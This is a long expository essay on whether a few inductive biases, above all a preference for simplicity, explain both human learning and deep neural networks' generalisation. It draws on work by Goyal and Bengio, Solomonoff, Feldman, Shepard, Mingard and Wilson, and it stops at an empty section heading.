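# Whether a Few General Inductive Principles Could Explain Both Human Cognition and Deep Learning

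## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

The few-principles hypothesis is that a short list of general principles explains intelligence in people and other animals, and that engineers could build the same principles into machines. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020, revised 2022) sets out the hypothesis for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Goyal and Bengio contrast a few principles with "an encyclopedic list of heuristics", a large set of rules of thumb that each suit one kind of problem.

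Goyal and Bengio compare the principles of intelligence to the laws of physics. A handful of equations governs the motion of air and water, but a forecaster still has to run a simulation to predict next week's weather. Similarly, they write, the principles of intelligence would not be enough to predict what a brain does, and simulating human-like intelligence might take a great deal of computation. On this view, human behaviour can be highly varied and still have a simple source. This also makes the hypothesis hard to test as a whole, since almost any behaviour is compatible with some unnamed set of principles. Researchers have to test each proposed principle separately.

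### Why every learner needs a bias

The principles are inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one conclusion over others that fit the data equally well.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. Most people would answer 0, on the rule "return the input". The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around after 18 as the hours do on a clock, fits the data equally well because the product is zero at each of the three observed points, but it gives 9 for 0. Altogether 19<sup>16</sup> rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three cases, and exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of them give each possible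 answer for 0, so the data alone do not favour any answer.

Family size does not distinguish the straight line from the odd rule above. A smaller family of rules has less room to fit data by luck, but this setting has 361 straight lines and also 361 cubic rules that share their first two terms with the odd one. A general preference for low-degree formulas doesn't work either, because it does badly on "round down to the nearest ten", which anyone would call simple.

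Past experience cannot supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule. Each day the world presents a number and kills every creature whose rule does not return that number unchanged. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule is right for those three numbers. But if the original population held every possible rule in equal proportion, only one survivor in nineteen lives through the fourth day, the rate expected by chance. Selection can only strengthen a bias that the starting population already had. In real biology, they argue, the starting population was never uniform, because simple machinery arises more readily than complicated machinery.

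Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. In a famous version, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner scores 50% on unseen cases when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Many people have concluded that each problem needs its own method, which would favour the long list of heuristics. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute this inference in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and almost all of those are patternless noise. Real datasets have a lot of structure and share much of it, so a single flexible learner with a suitable bias could do well on most problems people actually meet. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some bias, but how many biases it needs is an empirical question that depends on how much structure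 the world's problems share.

People's inductive biases show when they disagree about a puzzle that has one right answer. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses 13,606 attempts at 75 visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few before-and-after grids and has to infer the rule. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to turn a coloured region green if it had fewer than three tiles. Groups of participants made the same mistake of going by the regions' colour and ignoring their size. The researchers then trained neural networks with different built-in assumptions about what counts as a unit: a tile, a connected region, or everything of one colour. Networks whose assumption suited the puzzle badly made errors that resembled the human ones. This suggests that people may have similar biases, but the method includes a search for whichever assumption best reproduces a given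 human answer, so it shows that such a bias would be enough to cause the error without showing that people have it.

Engineers can give a network a bias in several ways. To make an image classifier give the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture, they can restrict the network's wiring, average its answers over shifted copies of the image, or add shifted copies to the training data. Other biases are unplanned and come from, for instance, the choice of training method. Goyal and Bengio borrow a description of built-in structure as "training data in disguise," because a good bias reduces the number of examples a network needs, sometimes exponentially. The benefit may therefore shrink as the dataset grows, and the fairest test for it is a new situation with few examples.

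### Three kinds of generalisation

In-distribution generalisation is good performance on new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the main mathematical theories of learning assume new cases come from that same source. Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on cases drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and there are no guarantees for it in general. The learner may get no examples from the new distribution, or only a handful to adapt with.

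Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts correctly. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, treat it as one kind of out-of-distribution problem. Their test uses a toy language in which the command "run twice and jump" should produce RUN RUN JUMP. If "jump" only appears after "and" in the training commands that contain "and", then a command with "and" that begins with "jump" is new, even though the learner has seen each of its words. Whether such a test counts as out-of-distribution depends on whether one compares the vocabulary, which is the same as in training, or the arrangement, which is different.

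Goyal and Bengio stress that more data of the same kind would not help here, because the missing combination has zero probability under the training distribution. Their example is science fiction, where a reader can follow a story about events that have happened to nobody, and even guess the ending. When they wrote, they judged the gap between people and machines on this kind of generalisation to be large, and they proposed their biases to close it.

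### How networks learn, and what attention does

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The network produces an output, a formula measures the error, and calculus shows whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce that error. The training program makes these changes and repeats the process, often millions of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. It does not specify any rules or concepts, so any that the trained network has come from the data, the architecture or the procedure itself.

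Attention is the operation by which a network weights stored items by how well their keys match a query, then reads out the weighted sum. Each stored item has two lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content. The part of the network that needs information produces a query. The network multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, and divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, which keeps the scores from growing just because the lists are long. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values in those proportions:

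$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables whose rows are the queries, keys and values. If three items get scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output is mostly the first value plus a little of the others. If the first score is 5 instead of 2, the first weight rises to about 0.99.

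Soft attention always blends items, while hard attention picks one and ignores the rest. Goyal and Bengio think hard attention is closer to human experience, since a person looking at an ambiguous drawing of a cube sees one interpretation at a time. Soft attention is more common in practice because gradient descent can train it end to end.

An ordinary layer uses the same connections for every input, while a network with attention computes for each input which items should influence which others. Goyal and Bengio compare this to a function in a computer program, which runs the same steps on any argument it receives.

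A transformer is a network made of many layers of this kind. In a language model, the items it processes are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every item uses queries to collect information from other items through several parallel attention operations, called heads. A small network then processes each item separately. Language models train by predicting the next piece of text, and each item in them can draw only on itself and earlier items.

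### The biases on the two lists

One of Goyal and Bengio's two lists contains biases that deep learning already uses. Networks represent an input as a pattern over many features and build complicated functions by stacking simpler ones. Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every place in an image, recurrent networks repeat the same step at every moment, and graph networks apply the same operation to every entity and relation. Attention ignores the order of its items unless the designer adds information about position. Pre-training on unlabelled data rests on the assumption that learning the structure of the inputs helps with later tasks.

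The other list contains biases they think people have and networks lacked. It relies on the idea of a high-level variable, an abstract quantity that people can put into words, such as an object, its position or a person's goal.

| Proposed bias | What the learner would assume |
|---|---|
| High-level variables play a causal role | The things worth representing are entities and attributes that bring about changes |
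| Changes in distribution come from interventions | When the world shifts, only one or a few variables or mechanisms have changed |
| Knowledge is generic | A rule such as "if X is hungry, X looks for food" fits any suitable X |
| Dependencies are sparse | Each relation involves only a few variables |
| Causal chains are short | Few steps link the events that matter, however far apart in time |
| Processing depends on context | Goals and expectations combine with incoming signals at every level |

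The paper uses two further ideas throughout. One is the module, a part of a learner with its own parameters that can specialise in one kind of computation. The other is the global workspace, a limited store that specialised processes compete to write to and all can read. Neither list includes a preference for simplicity, although Occam's razor is the most familiar answer to the puzzle of the three data points.

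### An explanatory claim and a design claim

The hypothesis combines an explanatory claim, that the same principles account for what people and networks do, with a design claim, that principles taken from people will improve machines. Goyal and Bengio move from one to the other within a few sentences of their abstract.

The explanatory claim and the engineering claim can each be true without the other. If networks trained on enough data come to respect sparse dependencies without any help, the explanatory claim would gain support, but building sparsity in by hand might not improve the networks. If a narrow shared memory, copied from human psychology, helps a network because it leaves fewer ways to overfit, while the human limit is only a side effect of how brains store things, the design would work but the shared explanation would be wrong.

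The confusion between explaining human thinking and building intelligent machines has a respectable history. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1974 saw "no boundary" between a theory of human thinking and a scheme for an intelligent machine, because he thought neither field had theories good enough to be worth separating. Lake and colleagues distinguish AI research that draws on human cognition from research that does not, and regard both as reasonable. They also cite a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge in their conclusion that methods not drawn from human cognition, such as better optimisation and larger networks, may also narrow the gap to it, though they doubt that scale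 is enough.

### The case for many tools

Minsky became the best-known opponent of the few-principles picture. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he wrote of intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), thirty years before Goyal and Bengio's paper, he rejected its central comparison with physics. He complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible, and urged them to "take our cue from biology rather than from physics". He argued that the brain consists of thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

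*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the view to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built with their students in the late 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. No single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera alone and needed other knowledge, such as which objects were likely to be there.

Evolutionary psychology reaches a similar position with a different argument. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) reject the idea that the mind consists mostly of a few general-purpose mechanisms that work the same way on any content. They argue that an environment does not itself determine what counts as a good response to it. Dung, for example, is food for fly larvae but a source of disease for people, and each species has circuits that respond accordingly. Because natural selection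 builds such circuits only for problems that recurred over many generations and affected reproduction, they expect many specialised ones. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) make the same case again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* compares such a mind to a Swiss Army knife, the usual image for this view.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes the mind as a toolbox of quick heuristics, each suited to certain environments. For example, a person asked which of two cities is larger can pick the one they recognise, if they recognise only one. If they recognise both, they can go through clues, starting with the most reliable, and decide on the first that separates the cities. Such rules deliberately ignore most of the available information. Goyal and Bengio cite Gigerenzer's work once, for the point that brains need fast inference.

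The two views overlap. Goyal and Bengio also propose a mind with specialised modules, and a few general principles of learning could produce many heuristics in a learner with varied experience. The views differ on where the specialised tools come from. If one kind of learner acquires them all from experience, a few principles can explain them. If evolution had to build each tool separately, no explanation would be much shorter than a list of the tools.

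### What would count as evidence

There are three questions to ask about any proposed principle: do people show it, do networks show it when nobody designed it in, and does building it in improve generalisation? The first two bear on the explanatory claim, which needs evidence from both people and networks, since a habit found only in people explains nothing about machines. The third bears on the design claim, and experiments address it by comparing a network that has the principle built in with an otherwise similar one that doesn't.

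A resemblance between people and networks is weak evidence that they share inductive principles if the task alone would have produced it. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both answer 144 when asked for twelve times twelve because it is the only right answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they work alike. Likewise, if no learner could predict the path of a ball without keeping track of its position, we should expect to find position in both a brain and a network, whether they rely on a few general principles or many heuristics. Ilievski and colleagues similarly distinguish matching the results of human generalisation, which they consider enough for people and machines to work together, from matching the process, which is what cognitive modellers want.

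Similarities between people and networks are more telling when the task leaves a choice open. For example, someone who sees 4, 8 and 11 mapped to themselves could defensibly predict anything for 0. If people and networks tend to favor the same answers among those that fit equally well, or make the same mistakes, the task cannot be the reason.

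## Preferring simple explanations

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, would settle the puzzle of the three data points in favor of "return the input," which takes far fewer words to state than the rule with the cubic term. To test whether people and networks follow this advice, researchers need to choose a measure of simplicity before they see the results. Otherwise, they could describe whatever a learner prefers as simple.

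### Measuring simplicity in bits

The usual measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D* the total is

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state whatever the hypothesis leaves uncertain, where an outcome with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A certain outcome takes no bits, the result of a fair coin toss takes one, and a one-in-a-thousand outcome takes about ten. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

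Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. Encoding the tosses takes 10 bits if the hypothesis is that the coin is fair. If the hypothesis is that it lands heads 70% of the time, encoding them takes only about 8.8 bits, but specifying 7 out of 10 from the eleven possible figures takes about 3.5 more, for a total of 12.3. The fair-coin hypothesis therefore gives the shorter description. If the coin instead lands heads 700 times in 1,000, the fair-coin hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, while the biased-coin hypothesis takes about 891, including 10 to specify the figure. A more complicated hypothesis is preferable once there are enough data for it to save more bits than are needed to specify its extra detail.

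Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical study of induction by computer program, turned the preference for short descriptions into a prior in 1964. A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The universal prior gives each hypothesis the weight

$$w(H)=2^{-K(H)}$$

where *K*(*H*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *H*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Someone who typed a program by tossing a coin for each bit would hit on one particular program of *K* bits with probability 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the weight is the chance of finding the hypothesis by blind typing. Every extra bit halves it. To update on data, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. The negative logarithm of that product is *K*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*), which is the description length again, with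 computer programs as the language.

Solomonoff's ideal learner predicts with a weighted average of all hypotheses rather than choosing one. Ebtekar and colleagues state that, over a whole sequence, this average loses at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) more bits than any single program of weight *w* in the mixture. If some 200-bit program predicts the sequence well, the learner loses at most 200 bits more than that program, however long the sequence is.

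No computer can run this learner, because no algorithm can compute *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Every experiment on simplicity therefore uses a stand-in for *K*, such as the length of a logical formula or the size of a compressed file.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Between two general-purpose languages, this length differs by at most the length of a translator, which hardly matters for an enormous dataset but can outweigh everything else in a small experiment. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, which could be described by its full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the words "Text of Hamlet", depending on what the reader already has. They add that any prior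 amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, since one can always give the most likely hypotheses the shortest names. A claim that learners prefer simplicity is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a language.

### Short formulas are easier for people to learn

Jacob Feldman, a psychologist at Rutgers University, used the language of elementary logic to describe categories. In Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), participants had to learn which pictures of invented "amoebas" belonged to a species. The amoebas differed in two-valued features, such as the size and shape of the nucleus. Feldman tested every logically distinct kind of category with three or four features and two, three or four members.

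The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of times features appear in its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not". A species of all the amoebas with a large nucleus has a complexity of 1. A species with large round nuclei and small square ones has a complexity of 4, for "large and round, or small and square". A species whose members each have an odd number of three possible features has a complexity of 10. Each of these species contains half of the eight possible amoebas, so a learner who memorised the members one by one would find them equally hard. Feldman found that people had more difficulty with categories of higher Boolean complexity.

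This result depends on the choice of connectives. With "exactly one of" as a fourth connective, the complexity of 4 would fall to 2, and the odd-number category's complexity would fall from 10 to 3. Yet people found the odd-number category the hardest when Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested the six kinds of category with three features and four members in 1961. The evidence supports a preference for short formulas in one language, where "exactly one of" takes a longer formula to express, but it doesn't show why people's minds would use that language.

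Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published alongside Feldman's results, called them important but asked how far they would extend beyond categories with two-valued features. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this question by testing categories spread over two dimensions, some regular and some highly irregular. The categories' complexity, measured by description length, accounted well for how well people learned both kinds.

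Nick Chater and the mathematician Paul Vitányi made the broadest case in *Simplicity* (2003), which reviews evidence that people choose among competing patterns by simplicity in perception, learning and higher-level thought. They measure the strength of the evidence for a pattern by how much the pattern compresses the data. For example, "forty dots, one centimetre apart" is much shorter than a list of forty positions, so a viewer has good reason to see a row. On this account, one principle would replace separate rules for grouping dots, recognising melodies and forming concepts.

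Exemplar theories explain category learning without any search for short rules. In these theories, a learner stores examples and judges a new item by its similarity to them. In a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman acknowledges that most contemporary theories are of this type and that simplicity plays surprisingly little part in them. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2008) kept the rules but dropped the idea that people settle on the single shortest one. Their model gives longer formulas a lower prior weight, allows for examples that break a rule, and averages over many candidate rules. That makes it closer to Solomonoff's learner than to a strict Occam's razor.

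### Why generalisation fades with distance

Exemplar theories need a formula for how similarity falls with distance, and the best-known ones take it from Shepard, who proposed a universal law of generalisation in 1987. Someone who learns that one berry is edible will be more likely to expect the same of a very similar berry than of a different one. Shepard's law is that this expectation falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two items. He inferred that distance from how often people or animals treated the items alike, not from physical measurements. He placed the items on a map so that the tendency to confuse two of them depended only on how far apart they were. When he plotted this tendency against distance for colours, shapes and speech sounds in people, and for colours in pigeons, the curves were close to exponential.

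Shepard then derived the curve from an argument about uncertainty. The learner knows that the first item has some consequence, such as being edible, and assumes that the items with this consequence occupy a connected region of the map. In one dimension, the region is an interval of unknown length *s*, and the first item is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. If the interval has length 10, a point 3 units to the right of the first item falls inside it with probability 0.7. In general, a point at distance *d* falls inside the interval with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*.

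The learner does not know *s*, so it has to average over the possible lengths. Suppose their probabilities follow *p*(*s*) = *m*<sup>2</sup>*s* e<sup>−*ms*</sup>. This distribution arises if long intervals are exponentially rarer than short ones, but a long interval is proportionally more likely to have included the first item at all. The expectation for a point at distance *d* is then

$$g(d)=\int_d^\infty\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)m^2s\,e^{-ms}\,ds=m^2\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,e^{-ms}\,ds$$

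Writing *u* for *s* − *d* takes a factor of e<sup>−*md*</sup> outside the integral, and what remains is the integral of *u* e<sup>−*mu*</sup> from zero to infinity, which equals 1/*m*<sup>2</sup>. The factors of *m*<sup>2</sup> cancel and leave

$$g(d)=e^{-md}$$

With *m* = 1, so that the average interval has length 2, the expectation is 37% at distance 1, 14% at distance 2 and 5% at distance 3.

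The curve is exactly exponential only for some choices of *p*(*s*), but its general shape is the same for any choice. Its steepness at distance *d* is the integral of *p*(*s*)/*s* over the intervals longer than *d*. As *d* grows, fewer intervals are that long, so the curve can only become flatter. Shepard thought evolution would have built this regularity into all thinking creatures, because it follows from uncertainty that they all face.

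Most of the early evidence for the law came from simple stimuli that varied in one or two ways. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested it on natural images, using hundreds of thousands of human judgements, and found that it held there too. A mathematical extension connects the law to simplicity by defining the distance between two items as the length of the shortest program that turns a description of one into a description of the other. This definition doesn't require placing the items on a map with a few dimensions.

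A similar curve would be harder to interpret in networks, because the softmax function in attention already contains an exponential. When all queries and keys have the same length, the matching score falls with the square of the distance between query and key. The attention weight therefore follows a bell curve, which is flat near the centre, where Shepard's curve is steepest. If a transformer's generalisation faded smoothly with distance, the attention formula alone could explain it.

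### What a network computes with random weights

Studying networks before training gives stronger evidence about them. A network's weights determine the function it computes, meaning the output it gives for each possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this relation the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others. A search that starts from random weights and stops when it fits the data is more likely to end at a function that takes up more of that space.

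Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, and a function gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Some are simple, such as the function that always gives 0 or the one that copies the first input, but nearly all are patternless strings of 128 digits. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could express almost any of these functions. The researchers drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function resulted. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting even one of them twice in ten billion draws would be about 1 in 7 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

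The stand-in for program length was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string of 128 digits from left to right. File compressors use the same idea. The probability of a function *f* stayed below a ceiling of the form

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where *K̃* is the stand-in, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling. The bound is one-sided: a complex function cannot be common, though a simple one may be rare. It comes from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which also describes how RNA molecules fold. That result does not prove that any particular map is biased. It gives the form that a bias must take if there is one, and so the researchers had to sample the network to find out. The curve they fitted implies that the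 probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

Other stand-ins gave similar results. One was the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function, which is very close to the measure Feldman used for people. Categories with short formulas are easier for people to learn, and functions with short formulas turn up more often in random networks. This resemblance is evidence for a shared bias, because the task does not force a preference for simplicity. But the resemblance is coarse, because the stand-ins correlate without agreeing on every function, and how often a function appears in random networks differs from how hard it is for a person to learn.

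### Weakening the bias to see what it does

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't prove that the simplicity bias makes networks generalise, because some other property of the architecture might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made this point about the earlier work, which some of them had done, and found a way to vary the bias on its own.

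Their method relies on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its total input to produce its output. In networks that use tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, drawing the initial weights from a wider spread makes the network's behaviour chaotic and weakens its preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues compared ten-layer tanh networks whose initial weights had a spread of 1 with otherwise identical ones with a spread of 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64.

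About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was complex. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complex one.

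Even in the weakly biased networks, simple functions were far more likely than complex ones. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to prevent overfitting, because there are so many more complex functions. There are about 2<sup>*K*</sup> functions of complexity *K*. If each has a probability of about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only slightly more slowly, as 2<sup>−0.9*K*</sup>, then functions of complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 0, and the network overfits. The two factors nearly cancelled in networks with a spread of 1 and in those with the common ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative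 ones with zero. Widening the spread barely changed the bias of ReLU networks.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted which functions training would find, without using any facts about the training procedure. A function that gives the wrong answer for a fraction *ε* of inputs has a probability of (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> of fitting *m* random training examples. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, the probability of fitting 64 examples is about 1 in 850. The researchers multiplied this probability by the network's prior probability of producing a function at each level of complexity. The result closely matched the functions that gradient descent found. Most of the preference for simplicity therefore comes from the architecture and the spread of the initial weights rather than from the training procedure.

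The evidence from larger problems is less direct because the networks are too big for the full calculation. On small datasets of handwritten digits and photographs, tanh networks with a wider spread also generalised worse, and a sample of their random functions was more complex. Mingard and colleagues claim only to address why large networks generalise at all, and they leave open why one good network does better than another. They expect biases from the optimiser to matter a great deal in systems such as GPT-4. They also found that networks with a strong bias towards simplicity had little advantage when the target was complex, and an even stronger bias would make complex targets hard to find at all.

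### Soft preferences instead of small models

Statisticians long taught that a model with more parameters than data points will memorise the noise in its data. Large networks seemed to break this rule. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could memorise completely random labels, yet the same networks generalised well when the labels were real. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that an old idea explains this behaviour. A learner can have a soft preference for simple hypotheses instead of excluding complicated ones, so that it uses complexity only when simpler hypotheses don't fit the data.

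Wilson's example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* with adjustable coefficients *w<sub>j</sub>*. The learner minimises its error on the data plus a penalty that grows with the power:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error on the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

If *γ* is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on *x* and 1,024 on *x*<sup>10</sup>. When the data fall on a straight line, the learner uses a straight line, even if it has 150 powers available. When the data are pure noise, it can still fit them exactly by using the high powers. The same combination of behaviors seemed mysterious in neural networks. In a comparison across training sets of different sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this type of penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial.

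A theorem puts a number on the benefit of simplicity. If a trained network has a Kolmogorov complexity of *K* bits, given its architecture, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its error rate on new cases from the same source is no more than

$$\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. Take 50,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05. A network with a million weights, stored in full at 32 bits each, gets a useless bound, since the square root comes to about 15 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. If someone can compress the network to 1,000 bytes, the square root is about 0.24, and the network's error on new cases is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Wilson reports a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on a standard set of photographs. The size of the compressed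 file matters, and the number of weights doesn't.

Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. Wilson says the reason is an open question, but suggests that adding weights increases the number of settings that give simple solutions faster than the number that overfit. As evidence, he cites a finding that networks whose weights are redrawn at random until they fit the data can generalise almost as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

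Soft preferences may also sometimes replace structure that engineers would otherwise build in. Wilson cites experiments in which networks with a soft preference for a symmetry, such as giving the same answer when a molecule rotates, worked as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data was only approximately symmetric. After training, some vision transformers gave more consistent answers for shifted images than convolutional networks, which are designed for that consistency but lose some of it to sampling errors between layers. In these cases, a general preference for compression seems to have led networks to learn a specific bias from the data.

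### A missing theorem

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers of science Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) dispute that Occam's razor, as researchers now apply it to deep learning, explains anything. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models and is measured by the class's capacity, which is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. Training error is guaranteed to be a good guide to future error, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class's capacity is finite. The three philosophers know of no comparable theorem for individual models, to which newer accounts apply the word "simplicity".

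The simplicity of a class of models can differ from the simplicity of the models in it. A small class consisting entirely of complicated models has low capacity, so the classical guarantee applies to it. The family of curves sin(*αx*) has only one adjustable number but infinite capacity, because a large enough *α* makes the curve wiggle through almost any pattern of labels. The simplicity of an individual model also depends on the language used to describe it, since an encoding that makes one model short can make another long. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that low complexity is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that calling it "Occam's razor" hides the need to defend it.

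Wilson's bound applies to a single trained network, so it looks like the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is useful only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. Both points seem right. A small bound gives good grounds to trust the compressed network on new cases from the same source. But it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces compressible networks when training on random labels does not. That explanation has to include some fact about photographs.

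Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several candidates for that fact. One is that the world is simple, but they find this hard to believe in general, and it is circular to infer it from the success of networks and then use it to explain that success. Another is that people select, label and tidy their datasets in ways that leave simple patterns to find. This explanation fits curated photographs better than raw internet text. A third option is to give up on a global explanation and defend the preference for simplicity separately for each subject. If that is the best defence, then a shared preference for simplicity explains the success of people and networks only in combination with facts about their shared environment.

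### Universal induction, compression and parsimony as frameworks

To explain why anyone should prefer simplicity, Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. Their version of the universal prior favours short programs that can consult everything the learner already has, including its software, its stored data and, for an AI with an internet connection, the web. They call these resources the learner's information vantage point. The choice of programming language then matters much less, because a short program can fetch a better-suited language if the learner has access to one.

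A theorem about the ideal learner shows that a rival can substantially out-predict it on some data only if the rival's code contains information about those data that the learner lacks. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write one. The theorem shows that no realistic alternative would do much better than the ideal learner, not that the learner will predict well, so it doesn't need to assume that the world is simple. However, the ideal learner has unlimited computing time, and whether brains or networks resemble it is a separate, empirical question.

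Ebtekar and colleagues think that modern networks roughly approximate it. Besides the work on random weights, they cite a proof that wide networks devote a disproportionate share of their possible weights to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They also cite experiments in which networks trained on the output of randomly generated programs predicted new sequences roughly as Solomonoff's learner would. They caution that the training data alone cannot explain this success, and that the networks must have had a suitable bias to begin with. In another line of work on learning as compression, *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from networks whose weights can take only two values.

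The computer scientists Yi Ma and Heung-Yeung Shum and the neuroscientist Doris Tsao argue in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) that two principles are the cornerstone of intelligence, natural or artificial. Their list is shorter than Goyal and Bengio's and leaves out Kolmogorov complexity. Parsimony determines what to learn, which is a compact and well-organised representation of the low-dimensional structure in the data. For example, photographs of a rotating pen contain millions of pixels, but they trace out a single curve because only the angle changes. Self-consistency determines how to learn, by requiring the system to regenerate its input from its representation so well that its own encoder cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

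Ma and colleagues reject the shortest program as a goal, because it is intractable to find and the resulting code would have no usable structure. Their own measure, rate reduction, is the number of bits needed to encode all the representations together minus the average number needed for each class separately:

$$\Delta R=R(Z)-R^c(Z)$$

Here *Z* stands for the representations. A network that makes this difference large spreads the classes apart and keeps each class compact. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the difference has a simple formula when each class fills a flat region of the space, so gradient descent can maximise it. To support the link with brains, Ma and colleagues cite recordings that show compact codes for objects in the visual system. They describe the paper as a statement of their position, not a full technical defence, and most of their examples are visual. Like Ebtekar and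 colleagues, they want one principle of simplicity for all intelligence, but the two groups have different quantities in mind. This matters for the few-principles hypothesis because a learner could do well on one quantity and badly on the other.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

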